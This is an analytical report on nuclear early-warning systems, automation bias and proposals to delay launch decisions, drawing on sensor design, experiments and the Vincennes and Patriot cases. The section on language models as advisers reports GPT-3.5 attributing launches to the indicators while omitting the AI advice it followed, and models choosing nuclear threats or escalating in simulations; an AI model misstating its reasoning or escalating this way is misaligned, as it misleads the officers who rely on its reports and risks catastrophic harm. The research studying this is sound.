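A single model that merges all the sensor data can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working if a sensor fails and speed up detection, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), which Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom wrote for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. But it can also make it hard to trace a result back to a particular sensor. A combined score of 95 per cent might mean that the satellite and the radar each produced good evidence, or that the satellite data looked overwhelming and the radar had detected nothing, and these situations call for very different responses.

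A well-trained fusion model might be right more often than two separate yes-or-no reports, because it can use weak evidence that each sensor alone would discard. But its faults affect everything it reports. If a flaw in the model caused one false alarm in a hundred, the calm figure in the worked example would again stay below 4 per cent, no matter how many sensors fed the model.

Separate models for each sensor would preserve more independence, and Richter and Tom suggest that such "dual algorithms" would be a sign of dual phenomenology. The models would also need separate training data, because two models trained on the same faulty simulation of an enemy missile could make the same mistake, even if one used only infrared data and the other only radar. Commanders could still use a fused picture as an aid if they also saw the result from each sensor and based their confidence on these individual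 results.

### China

Richter and Tom cite a 2025 Pentagon assessment that China has several large warning radars and infrared satellites, meant to let it strike back before an enemy's first warheads explode. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom judge that it probably does not require two sensors to agree.

They base this judgment mainly on what Chinese military researchers publish. Several studies use machine learning to combine data from different sensors into one result, and official writings stress fast reaction. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found more concern about missed attacks than about false alarms. An official at a research academy for China's missile forces won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command procedures.

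Some evidence points the other way. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and researchers at an air force academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion does not rule out a separate confirmation rule and that they cannot judge the matter with high confidence.

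Their case is plausible but indirect. A government would probably keep such a rule secret, so its absence from journals is weak evidence that no rule exists. The United States also wants software that merges sensor data with intelligence, and an outsider who read only its research plans might wrongly conclude that it had no tradition of dual phenomenology. The Chinese studies describe what researchers hope to build and don't show how officers would handle an alarm.

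### Russia

Soviet designers also wanted warnings to come from two sets of detectors that used different physics. Podvig (1994) writes that they could not follow this principle strictly because the Soviet Union never completed its radar network. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) reports that the first complete system had no radar coverage to the north and north-west, and that its satellites could not detect launches from submarine patrol areas. An attack could therefore have come from a direction covered by only one kind of sensor, or by neither.

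The United States had radars in Greenland and Britain, far in front of its own territory, but the Soviet Union had no such sites. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) explains that satellites could provide independent confirmation but could not give Soviet leaders more time to decide, because the radars would detect the missiles so late.

The Soviet solution was to wait for a different kind of confirmation:

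1. The warning system raised an alarm and classified it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. The General Staff's duty officer validated the alarm and connected the top political and military leaders.
3. If they agreed, the leaders issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
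5. The leaders could then order retaliation, or decide against it.

Soviet planners could accept the wait because they expected enough weapons to survive. According to one document that Podvig cites, only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The preliminary command carried its own risk because it also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected explosions and found that the leadership was gone.

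This account depends largely on interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories, and Podvig warns that documentary evidence is limited. It is also unclear how far the account applies today. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if there is "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Neither passage, as Podvig quotes it, defines reliable data or requires two kinds of sensor. He thinks the wording may be meant to make an attacker uncertain, and that the reasons for the older procedure still hold.

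Russia relies on other checks, but they are not fully independent. Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian security researcher who served in the Soviet air force, writes that permission to use nuclear weapons requires codes from at least two of the three briefcases held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Two people are less likely to panic than one, but both would be acting on the same warning. Ryabikhin (2019) also writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that software sets the threat level automatically. The designers eventually dropped a separate visual channel that let satellite operators judge the data for themselves. An operator can still use another communication line to argue that a warning is false.

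*Early warning*, an inventory on Podvig's website, lists modern radars at sites around Russia in 2026, contrary to his 2003 forecast that the country would never have a radar network able to warn of an attack. The condition of Russia's warning satellites is less certain. Four might have been working in January 2026, enough to cover all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. If the satellites fail, Russia can still declare a missile attack on radar data alone. Barrett and colleagues cite an account that operators might then apply stricter criteria and track the targets for longer, which would partly make up for the missing sensor but use some of the little time left.

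## When people override a machine's warning

Even when a second sensor shows that a warning is false, someone has to notice the discrepancy and act on it. Stanislav Petrov rejected a false warning in 1983, but overriding a warning is a mistake if the warning is true.

| | The person accepts the report | The person rejects the report |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is right | A correct warning | A harmful override, such as dismissing a real attack |
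| The machine is wrong | A false alarm gets through | A successful override, such as Petrov's |

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, makes people more likely to accept a false alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when there is good reason to rely on it, and it makes harmful overrides more likely.

### A simulated version of Petrov's choice

In the experiment closest to Petrov's situation, an undergraduate research project, 113 people worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 1 minute 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

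One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system, although the researcher controlled its content. The assessments were reliable in all four practice crises for one of these groups, but for the other, the system once reported a very high risk when the indicators were plainly calm. In the fifth crisis, the indicators again suggested little danger, but the system estimated a 67 per cent chance of an attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

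| Group | Participants who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the total of 113. Because the groups are so small, the true difference between the first two groups could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

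The AI's assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators, so it added no new evidence. Still, the eleven people who launched may have been reasonable to trust it, because an adviser that had been right four times out of four might be better at reading the indicators than they were. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the experiment cannot show whether people were deferring to a machine in particular or to any adviser with a good record.

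About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and nobody faced any consequences. Real officers might take more care because the stakes are high. Or they might defer to the system more, because they would be under greater stress, would have far more data than they could read and might have relied on the system for years.

Seeing the AI fail once appeared to solve the problem. But the fifth crisis was always a false alarm, so the experiment could not show whether these participants had learned to weigh the evidence or to ignore the AI. If they were ignoring it, they would also have dismissed a correct warning.

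### Advice on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

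People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance that they would switch to follow the AI was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge are the most likely to overrate AI. Some of the people who switched were correcting a mistake, so these figures are not rates of automation bias.

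Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could reasonably stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform such a simple task differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later cast doubt on this. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

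On the easier images, where participants could check the AI's advice for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

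Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they take as a sign of algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. The number of trials in their analysis is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which people's first answer already agreed with the AI and they had no advice to reject.

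The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the description gave the cadets no good reason to trust it more. The same description could mislead a warning officer, because a system can have an excellent record on ordinary missile tracks without having any record on nuclear attacks.

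It is unclear whether training explains the cadets' better results, because the academy selects its students and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets were also not warning officers. The experiment tested only whether people followed bad advice, so it does not show whether they would fail to act if a machine missed an attack and gave no alert.

Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If this holds for warning officers, improving a system would reduce false alarms but make officers less likely to catch those that remained.

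### Language models as advisers

The student project also ran the crisis simulation on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. With advice from the reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation was that the indicators themselves looked dangerous, with no mention of the advice. An officer reading that explanation would think a second system had independently reached the same conclusion from the evidence.

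Both models are now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or conflict, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

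The researchers asked each model each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. They shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the variation. A commander who received one recommendation would not know whether the model would give a different one if asked again. Repeating the question could reveal an unstable answer, but five matching answers would not be independent confirmation, since they would all come from the same model.

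In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival nuclear states. Jensen and colleagues report that the models often responded to threats by escalating and never made concessions. Neither study tested whether a model could recognise a false warning or whether a person would catch the model's mistake.

Research on everyday chatbot use gives some reason for concern. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a Wharton business school study in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some followed the model's output even when they knew it was wrong. According to the article, there was little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring its own staff for such effects.

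### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking with weapons control, and its recordings let investigators compare what the computer had registered with what the crew told the captain. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains both.

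| | What the system recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code used by civilian aircraft | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,900 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Route | Inside a civilian air corridor, a few miles from its centre | Leaving its route to move into an attack position |

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A sailor selected the airliner on his console and saw a military code. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because the area his equipment was checking did not move with the airliner. He had to move it by hand, and he left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and much of the air-defence team accepted this.

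In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, another sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported him, though it is unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain's main air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a screen in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. The large displays the captain was watching could not show altitude. Navy medical experts thought the sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

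One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the crew continued to treat the aircraft as hostile. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilots were not listening to the emergency frequency. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of a possible threat.

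The captain's superior approved the engagement but had no live data link to check the report. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the aircraft at about 11,000 feet and judged it was not a threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims.

Aegis recorded accurate data, which the crew misread or connected to the wrong aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people made that decision. The inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of the case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer.

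Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was still approaching and even a climbing aircraft could attack. The military was investigating itself, so its findings on blame deserve some caution. The recordings, which show that the crew misreported the altitude, are much stronger evidence.

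### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had misclassified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon.

Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind, when most approaching objects would be hostile and crews would have only seconds to respond. In Iraq, however, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, so even a very low error rate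 was enough to kill friendly crews.

The operators also had little evidence they could use to challenge the software. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Links between batteries and other radars were weak, so a crew could be working almost alone. A British summary quoted by The Register (2004) describes the crew that shot down the Tornado as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", and notes that they lacked equipment that might have helped them identify the aircraft.

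Training was also a problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years. The Army acknowledged in a briefing that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. Making every engagement wait for a person would have reduced the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft, but it might have let more missiles through. The Board could not establish the exact causes of the shootdowns, so automation bias is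 only part of the explanation.

### The war with Iran, 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* treated a Kuwaiti Patriot battery as the likely cause and linked the incident to the dangers of automated weapons.

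Other reports suggest that a pilot shot down the US F-15s. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* adds that Kuwaiti F/A-18s were in the air defending against drones. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that Iranian pilots said on state television in June that their raid had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in claiming credit. None of these accounts establishes that software misidentified the aircraft.

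A strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the war killed at least 165 civilians, according to Iranian officials. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary Pentagon assessment found the United States at fault. The New York Times (2026) reports that the military's target data still labelled the school as a military site, although it had been separate from the neighbouring base for about a decade. These preliminary findings suggest that outdated information contributed to the strike, but they do not establish that AI played a part.

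The false report about the Chinese ship remains the clearest case from the war of an AI error that people caught.

### When operators stop believing alarms

Operators who see many false alarms may begin to ignore real ones. Sodders reported 1,200 false tracks for every real event in US missile warning. At that rate, an operator who rejected every track would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every missile. Experience therefore reinforces the habit of rejecting tracks, and nothing corrects it until a real missile appears.

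Low trust in such alarms is reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when operators stop examining the evidence. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. One memorable failure could therefore reduce trust more than the system's overall record justifies.

Organisations can also switch off a troublesome alarm. In 1997 a Korean Air jet crashed into a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. American aviation officials had restricted a ground-based system that warned controllers when aircraft were too low, because it produced too many nuisance alarms. Investigators listed the restriction as a contributing factor. There is no comparable public case from nuclear warning, where operators have never had to decide whether to believe an alarm about a real attack.

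Missing a real attack can make commanders readier to act on a false alarm. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the crew failed to recognise the threat in time. The US military then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The Vincennes inquiry lists the attack on the Stark among the influences on the captain's decision to fire a year later.

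### What a working override needs

To override a machine's warning, people need evidence that does not depend on the machine's conclusion. Participants in the crisis simulation had such evidence because they could read all 25 indicators, yet nearly a third of those with a reliable AI still launched. The crew of the Vincennes had the correct altitude, but the captain could not see it on the displays he was using. Warning officers therefore need the separate sensor readings on their main screen, next to the machine's assessment. They could also record their own judgment before the software shows its answer, which would take a few seconds and make a later change of mind visible to everyone.

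More explanation from the machine may not help. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The better designs prompted people to check the result themselves. For a missile warning, a useful prompt might be "the radar should detect this object within four minutes", because an officer can see whether that happens.

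A missile's flight time limits how long people have to check a warning. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes, and he spent most of them directing another battle. Adding a human check without reserving time for it may only create someone to blame afterwards. The officer who reviews a warning should have no other urgent task. This supports Hart and Goldwater's recommendation to separate the people who assess an attack from those who respond to it.

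The person who doubts a warning must also have the authority to stop the response to it. On the Vincennes, a junior officer could suggest that the aircraft was commercial, but the crew could fire without resolving that doubt. The captain's superior had the authority to refuse but could not see the data, so his approval was a second decision based on no new evidence. A useful rule would require the crew to answer a specific objection, such as "the altitude is increasing", before going further.

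Training should include false alarms that instructors insert into the system. If five crews shared the watch and the system produced 2.5 serious false alarms a year, each crew would see one only about every two years. Drills can provide far more practice. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. After the Vincennes disaster, Fogarty suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies.

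The drills must also include realistic attacks. Otherwise, officers will learn to always reject the alarm, as the participants who saw the AI fail may have done. Instructors should score both mistakes, accepting a false alarm and rejecting a real one. An officer would have to handle about 29 false alarms without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that he or she accepts fewer than one in ten.

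These exercises can themselves cause false alarms. Test data reached live screens at NORAD in 1979, and a 2018 drill in Hawaii led to a public alert. Instructors should therefore run them on separate equipment, even though officers will then know they are training and may behave differently.

Officers also need to know that a reasoned refusal will not end their careers, even if it proves wrong. The Soviet military reprimanded Petrov over his logbook after he had correctly rejected an alarm. The US Navy reprimanded the captain of the Stark, who had failed to defend his ship, but Crowe found no culpable conduct on the Vincennes. Crist had written a letter censuring the air-defence adviser for not checking the altitude, and the defence secretary ordered Crist to withdraw it. There may have been good reasons for each decision, but officers could conclude from these cases that hesitating is more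 dangerous for them than shooting. Reviewers could reduce this pressure by judging officers on the evidence available at the time and the checks they made, and could still punish negligence.

The system needs a safe default for when nobody answers. A defensive weapon might reasonably fire at a missile seconds from impact unless someone stops it. For nuclear retaliation, silence should never count as approval, because a mistaken launch is irreversible and survivable forces can respond later. The system should still send the warning to the next command post, so that an absent or injured officer cannot block it.

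An enemy could try to exploit this default of waiting by killing officers or cutting their communications to delay a response. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that countries worried about losing their ability to retaliate are the most likely to accept risky automation. Those countries would also find it hardest to accept a default of waiting.

### How many people should decide

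Officers can override the machine by cancelling its alarm or by declaring an attack it has not detected. If they wrongly cancel an alarm, the country may lose warning time, though it can still retaliate with the forces that survive. If they wrongly declare an attack, they could start a nuclear war.

There is little public research on how many people each decision should require, but a calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each officer accepts one false alarm in ten and rejects one real attack in ten, and their errors are independent.

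| Rule for cancelling an alarm | False alarms that get through | Real attacks that officers cancel |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three can cancel | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of three must agree to cancel | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to cancel | 27% | 0.1% |

With 2.5 serious false alarms a year, if any one of three officers could cancel an alarm, a false one would get past them about every 400 years. If two officers had to agree to cancel, one would get through about every 14 years, and if all three had to agree, about every 18 months. But if any one officer could cancel an alarm, the officers would also cancel more than a quarter of real attack warnings.

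A country with survivable forces might accept a rule that lets one officer's doubt block a launch recommendation, because waiting would do it relatively little harm. The rule would work poorly for reversible protective steps, such as sending bombers into the air or moving leaders to safety, so those could go ahead despite the officer's doubt.

Real officers will not be as independent as the calculation assumes. On the Vincennes, four people believed the aircraft was descending, and they could hear one another over the ship's internal circuits. Putting the officers at different command posts, with their own sensor feeds, would help. They should also give their first judgments before they hear anyone else's.

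Declaring an unseen attack needs a stricter rule, partly because officers have many more chances to get it wrong. Serious alarms occur a few times a year, but an officer could wrongly declare an attack on any shift, and three shifts a day make about 1,100 a year. If the officer in charge did so once in 10,000 shifts, there would be a false declaration about every nine years. If a second officer had to agree, and wrongly did so one time in ten, there would be one about every 90 years.

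If a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and is working properly, the absence of an alarm makes an attack about a hundred times less likely. Officers who believe the system has missed an attack should therefore have strong evidence from another source, such as a separate radar. But a single officer should always be able to ask other posts to look again, because a mistaken request does little harm.

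A serious objection to making warnings easy to cancel is that anyone who can cancel one on their own is a single point of failure. That person might be confused, ill or working for the enemy, and an attacker would need to deceive or corrupt only one officer. Petrov's success does not refute this objection, because another officer with the same power might have dismissed a real attack. It is also unclear whether Petrov could cancel a warning on his own.

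One way to reduce the danger is to let a single officer dispute an alarm but not delete it. The warning would still go to the other command posts, with the officer's reason attached, such as "no radar contact after the expected time". Until someone resolved the dispute, nobody could present the attack as confirmed. Cancelling the alarm would require a second officer at another post, using separate data.

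This would protect against a mistaken or disloyal officer, but whoever receives the disputed warning would still be under pressure. A rule that binds only the warning officers can give the president better information, but it cannot keep a president who believes the alarm from acting on it.

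## Requiring a delay before a launch decision

A decision delay is a required wait between an attack warning and any irreversible order. It would limit the leader who gives the order, unlike a rule for warning officers. A wait of about half an hour would expose a false alarm, but in a real attack the country could lose missiles and command posts during the wait, and the leader could be killed.

### How little time there is

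The deadline for a decision depends on how long it takes to launch. In Blair's timetable, the last land-based missile leaves ten minutes after the president decides. The Pentagon needs about three minutes to prepare and send the order, crews need two to authenticate it, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five. The table applies the same steps to an attack from a submarine near the US coast, assuming its first warhead lands after 15 minutes.

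| Step | Minutes after launch, land-based attack | Minutes after launch, submarine attack |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| Officers finish briefing the president | 10 | 10 |
| Ground radars report | 10–15 | Within minutes of launch |
| Last chance to decide if all the silo missiles are to escape | 17 | 5 |
| Last chance to decide if any are to escape | 22 | 10 |
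| The first warheads land | 27 | 15 |

The president has seven minutes to decide in an attack by land-based missiles, but in a submarine attack the deadline for saving every silo missile passes five minutes before the briefing ends. The submarine estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the first warheads would probably hit Washington or the coast before others reached the missile fields inland.

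The flight times follow from physics, but the other figures are estimates. Blair's figures are unofficial, and the submarine deadlines are calculated from them. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, which is roughly consistent with Blair's five minutes to the first launch.

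Estimates of the president's thinking time vary more. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives less than a minute for the briefing and less than ten minutes to decide. Common Dreams' *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk* gives 10 to 15 minutes, but this includes time to judge whether the warning is accurate.

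American submarines and bombers are much slower to respond. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) estimates that submarines need about 15 minutes after receiving an order, while NTI's estimate is 12. Blair expects submarines to start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have landed, and bombers to attack only after 8 to 12 hours. The main reasons to rush are therefore to launch the missiles in silos before they are destroyed and to send an order while the president and the command system still exist.

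China may be working to a similar timetable. According to a Pentagon report summarised by Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM about 90 seconds after launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes.

Launch crews cannot be relied on to delay a launch after the order. Knight-Boyle explains that five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 American missiles, and that two crews are enough to launch them. The launch would go ahead even if the other six officers refused, and nobody can recall a missile in flight. A delay therefore has to come before the order or be part of it.

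### Five kinds of delay

The table compares the main proposals. Its judgments are partly inferences from how each would work.

| Kind of delay | What enforces it | Can another country verify it? | Can the leader bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy against launch on warning | The leader's instructions, and the war plans and training based on them | No, although missiles kept ready to fire would cast doubt on it | Yes, immediately |
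| Waiting for confirmed nuclear explosions | Military procedure, possibly with technical locks | Hardly | Yes, unless a lock prevents it |
| A delayed order that can be cancelled | The launch time written into the order | No | Yes, by ordering an immediate launch |
| Physical changes to missiles | The time it takes to reverse them | Sometimes, by inspection | Not before the attack lands, if reversing them takes long enough |
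| Keeping submarines farther away | Distance | Hardly, without revealing where they are | Yes, by moving them closer, which takes time |

**A policy against launch on warning** is the easiest to adopt. In 2015 two retired generals, the American James Cartwright and the Russian Vladimir Dvorkin, urged both countries to give up their plans to launch on warning. A US president could adopt the policy without Congress, but the next president could undo it just as easily, and Knight-Boyle doubts that any president would choose to limit their own authority. The policy could still change behaviour, because crews and advisers who stopped rehearsing prompt launches might present waiting as the normal response.

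**Waiting for nuclear explosions** was the basis of the Soviet procedure that Podvig described. It required confidence that someone could still retaliate if the leaders were dead. Barrett describes Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union reportedly developed for this purpose in the 1980s. Its sensors monitor for the light, radioactivity, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detect one and the links to the leadership fail, an officer in a bunker can order a launch. Western analysts disagree about how much of the system the Soviet Union put into service. Its main purpose may have been to reassure Soviet generals so they would accept it as an alternative to launching on warning or striking first.

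Explosions are much stronger evidence of an attack than a sensor track, but they can also mislead. Barrett notes that about eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the force of at least a thousand tonnes of TNT. US satellites registered one over the Pacific in October 1990 as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took months to establish what it was. A terrorist bomb in Moscow during a crisis would be more dangerous, because it could set off the sensors and cut the links to the leadership at the same time.

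A delayed order would let the president respond without launching anything immediately. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, calls this "decide under attack". In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), he proposes that the president order submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles to strike in a few hours. The president would cancel the order if no warheads landed, but the strike would go ahead if the attack killed the president.

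Winnefeld wants to prevent both a launch on a false alarm and a failure to respond to a real attack because the president is too unsure. The delay would be optional, since the president could still order an immediate launch. Falcone and colleagues add that the president could choose which forces to include, for example keeping bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side.

The plan would fail if the president issued a delayed order on a false alarm and nobody could cancel it. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely, since it would require the untimely loss of the command system or of a president with no successor available. But the false alarm and the failure to cancel might not be independent, because an intruder who faked the attack might also try to block the cancellation. Falcone and colleagues recognise this weakness, but reply that if no attack had occurred, other means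 of communication would still be working.

A delayed order also makes launching the default, because the strike goes ahead unless someone cancels it. A president might give such an order on weaker evidence, expecting to be able to cancel it later. Requiring a second order after the wait would remove this danger, but an enemy could then prevent retaliation by killing everyone authorised to give the second order.

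**Physical changes** that make weapons slower to launch, known as de-alerting, range from using a switch in each silo to storing warheads away from their missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists has proposed using the safety switch that prevents a launch while maintenance workers are in a silo. Crews would presumably have to visit the silos to turn the switches back. Such a change can bind a leader, because no order could make the missiles ready before an incoming attack landed.

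In 1991 Washington and Moscow took thousands of warheads off high alert, and the United States stopped keeping its bombers on constant alert. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010) considers this a poor precedent because the two sides no longer needed most of those weapons, and both kept other missiles ready to launch.

Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, raises a practical problem. The Minuteman's guidance system is meant to stay on all the time and often fails to restart after maintenance, so planners would not know how many missiles would return to service, or how soon. A switch that blocked ignition but left the guidance running might avoid this.

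**Keeping submarines farther away** was one of the two remedies in Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental war. A missile travels roughly seven kilometres per second, so moving a submarine back by 4,000 kilometres would add almost ten minutes to the 15 in the example. Barrett also suggests that, once Russia has enough warning satellites, American submarines stay in areas those satellites can watch, so that Russia could see that they had not fired. But either measure would make the submarines easier to find by reducing the area an enemy had to search, and a president is able to wait because they are hard to find.

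### What governments have committed to

No nuclear-armed state appears to have publicly required a minimum delay before a launch decision. The United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on de-alerting in December 2007, but its resolutions do not bind states. Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert". In its 2010 review, his administration considered keeping fewer land-based missiles on alert but decided to keep nearly all of them ready.

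The Pentagon is not planning another full review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). It is carrying out a less formal "nuclear strategy review", which Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) said in August was still under way.

Some American proposals would slow the president down, but mainly when the United States uses nuclear weapons first. One bill would require Congress to approve a first strike. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require senior officials to certify that an order is valid and legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". A president who believed a false alarm would presumably claim that exception.

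China may be moving towards faster retaliation. Gebara (2026) told Congress that China was shifting towards launch on warning despite its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In a white paper quoted by the Miami Herald, China says it is improving its early warning and "rapid response". That is consistent with a shift towards launch on warning, but it does not commit China to launching before impact.

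### Is launch on warning already the policy?

American officials have long kept the option of launching on warning while denying that they rely on it. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive, suggests that firing on warning was the best military answer to submarine attacks on missile sites. Falcone and colleagues date the formal adoption of launch under attack to 1979. Yet in 1982 Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, said that launch on warning "is not and never has been U.S. policy", because it left too little time for a good decision.

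Ford thinks the two sides often argue about different points. Critics correctly point out that crews can launch some missiles within minutes, and officials correctly reply that nobody has committed the president to launching them. By some accounts, crews in the late Cold War could have launched about 90 per cent of the Minuteman force within three minutes of an authenticated order. But the United States and the Soviet Union also spent heavily on submarines and other forces that could survive an attack, which would make little sense if they had always intended to launch first.

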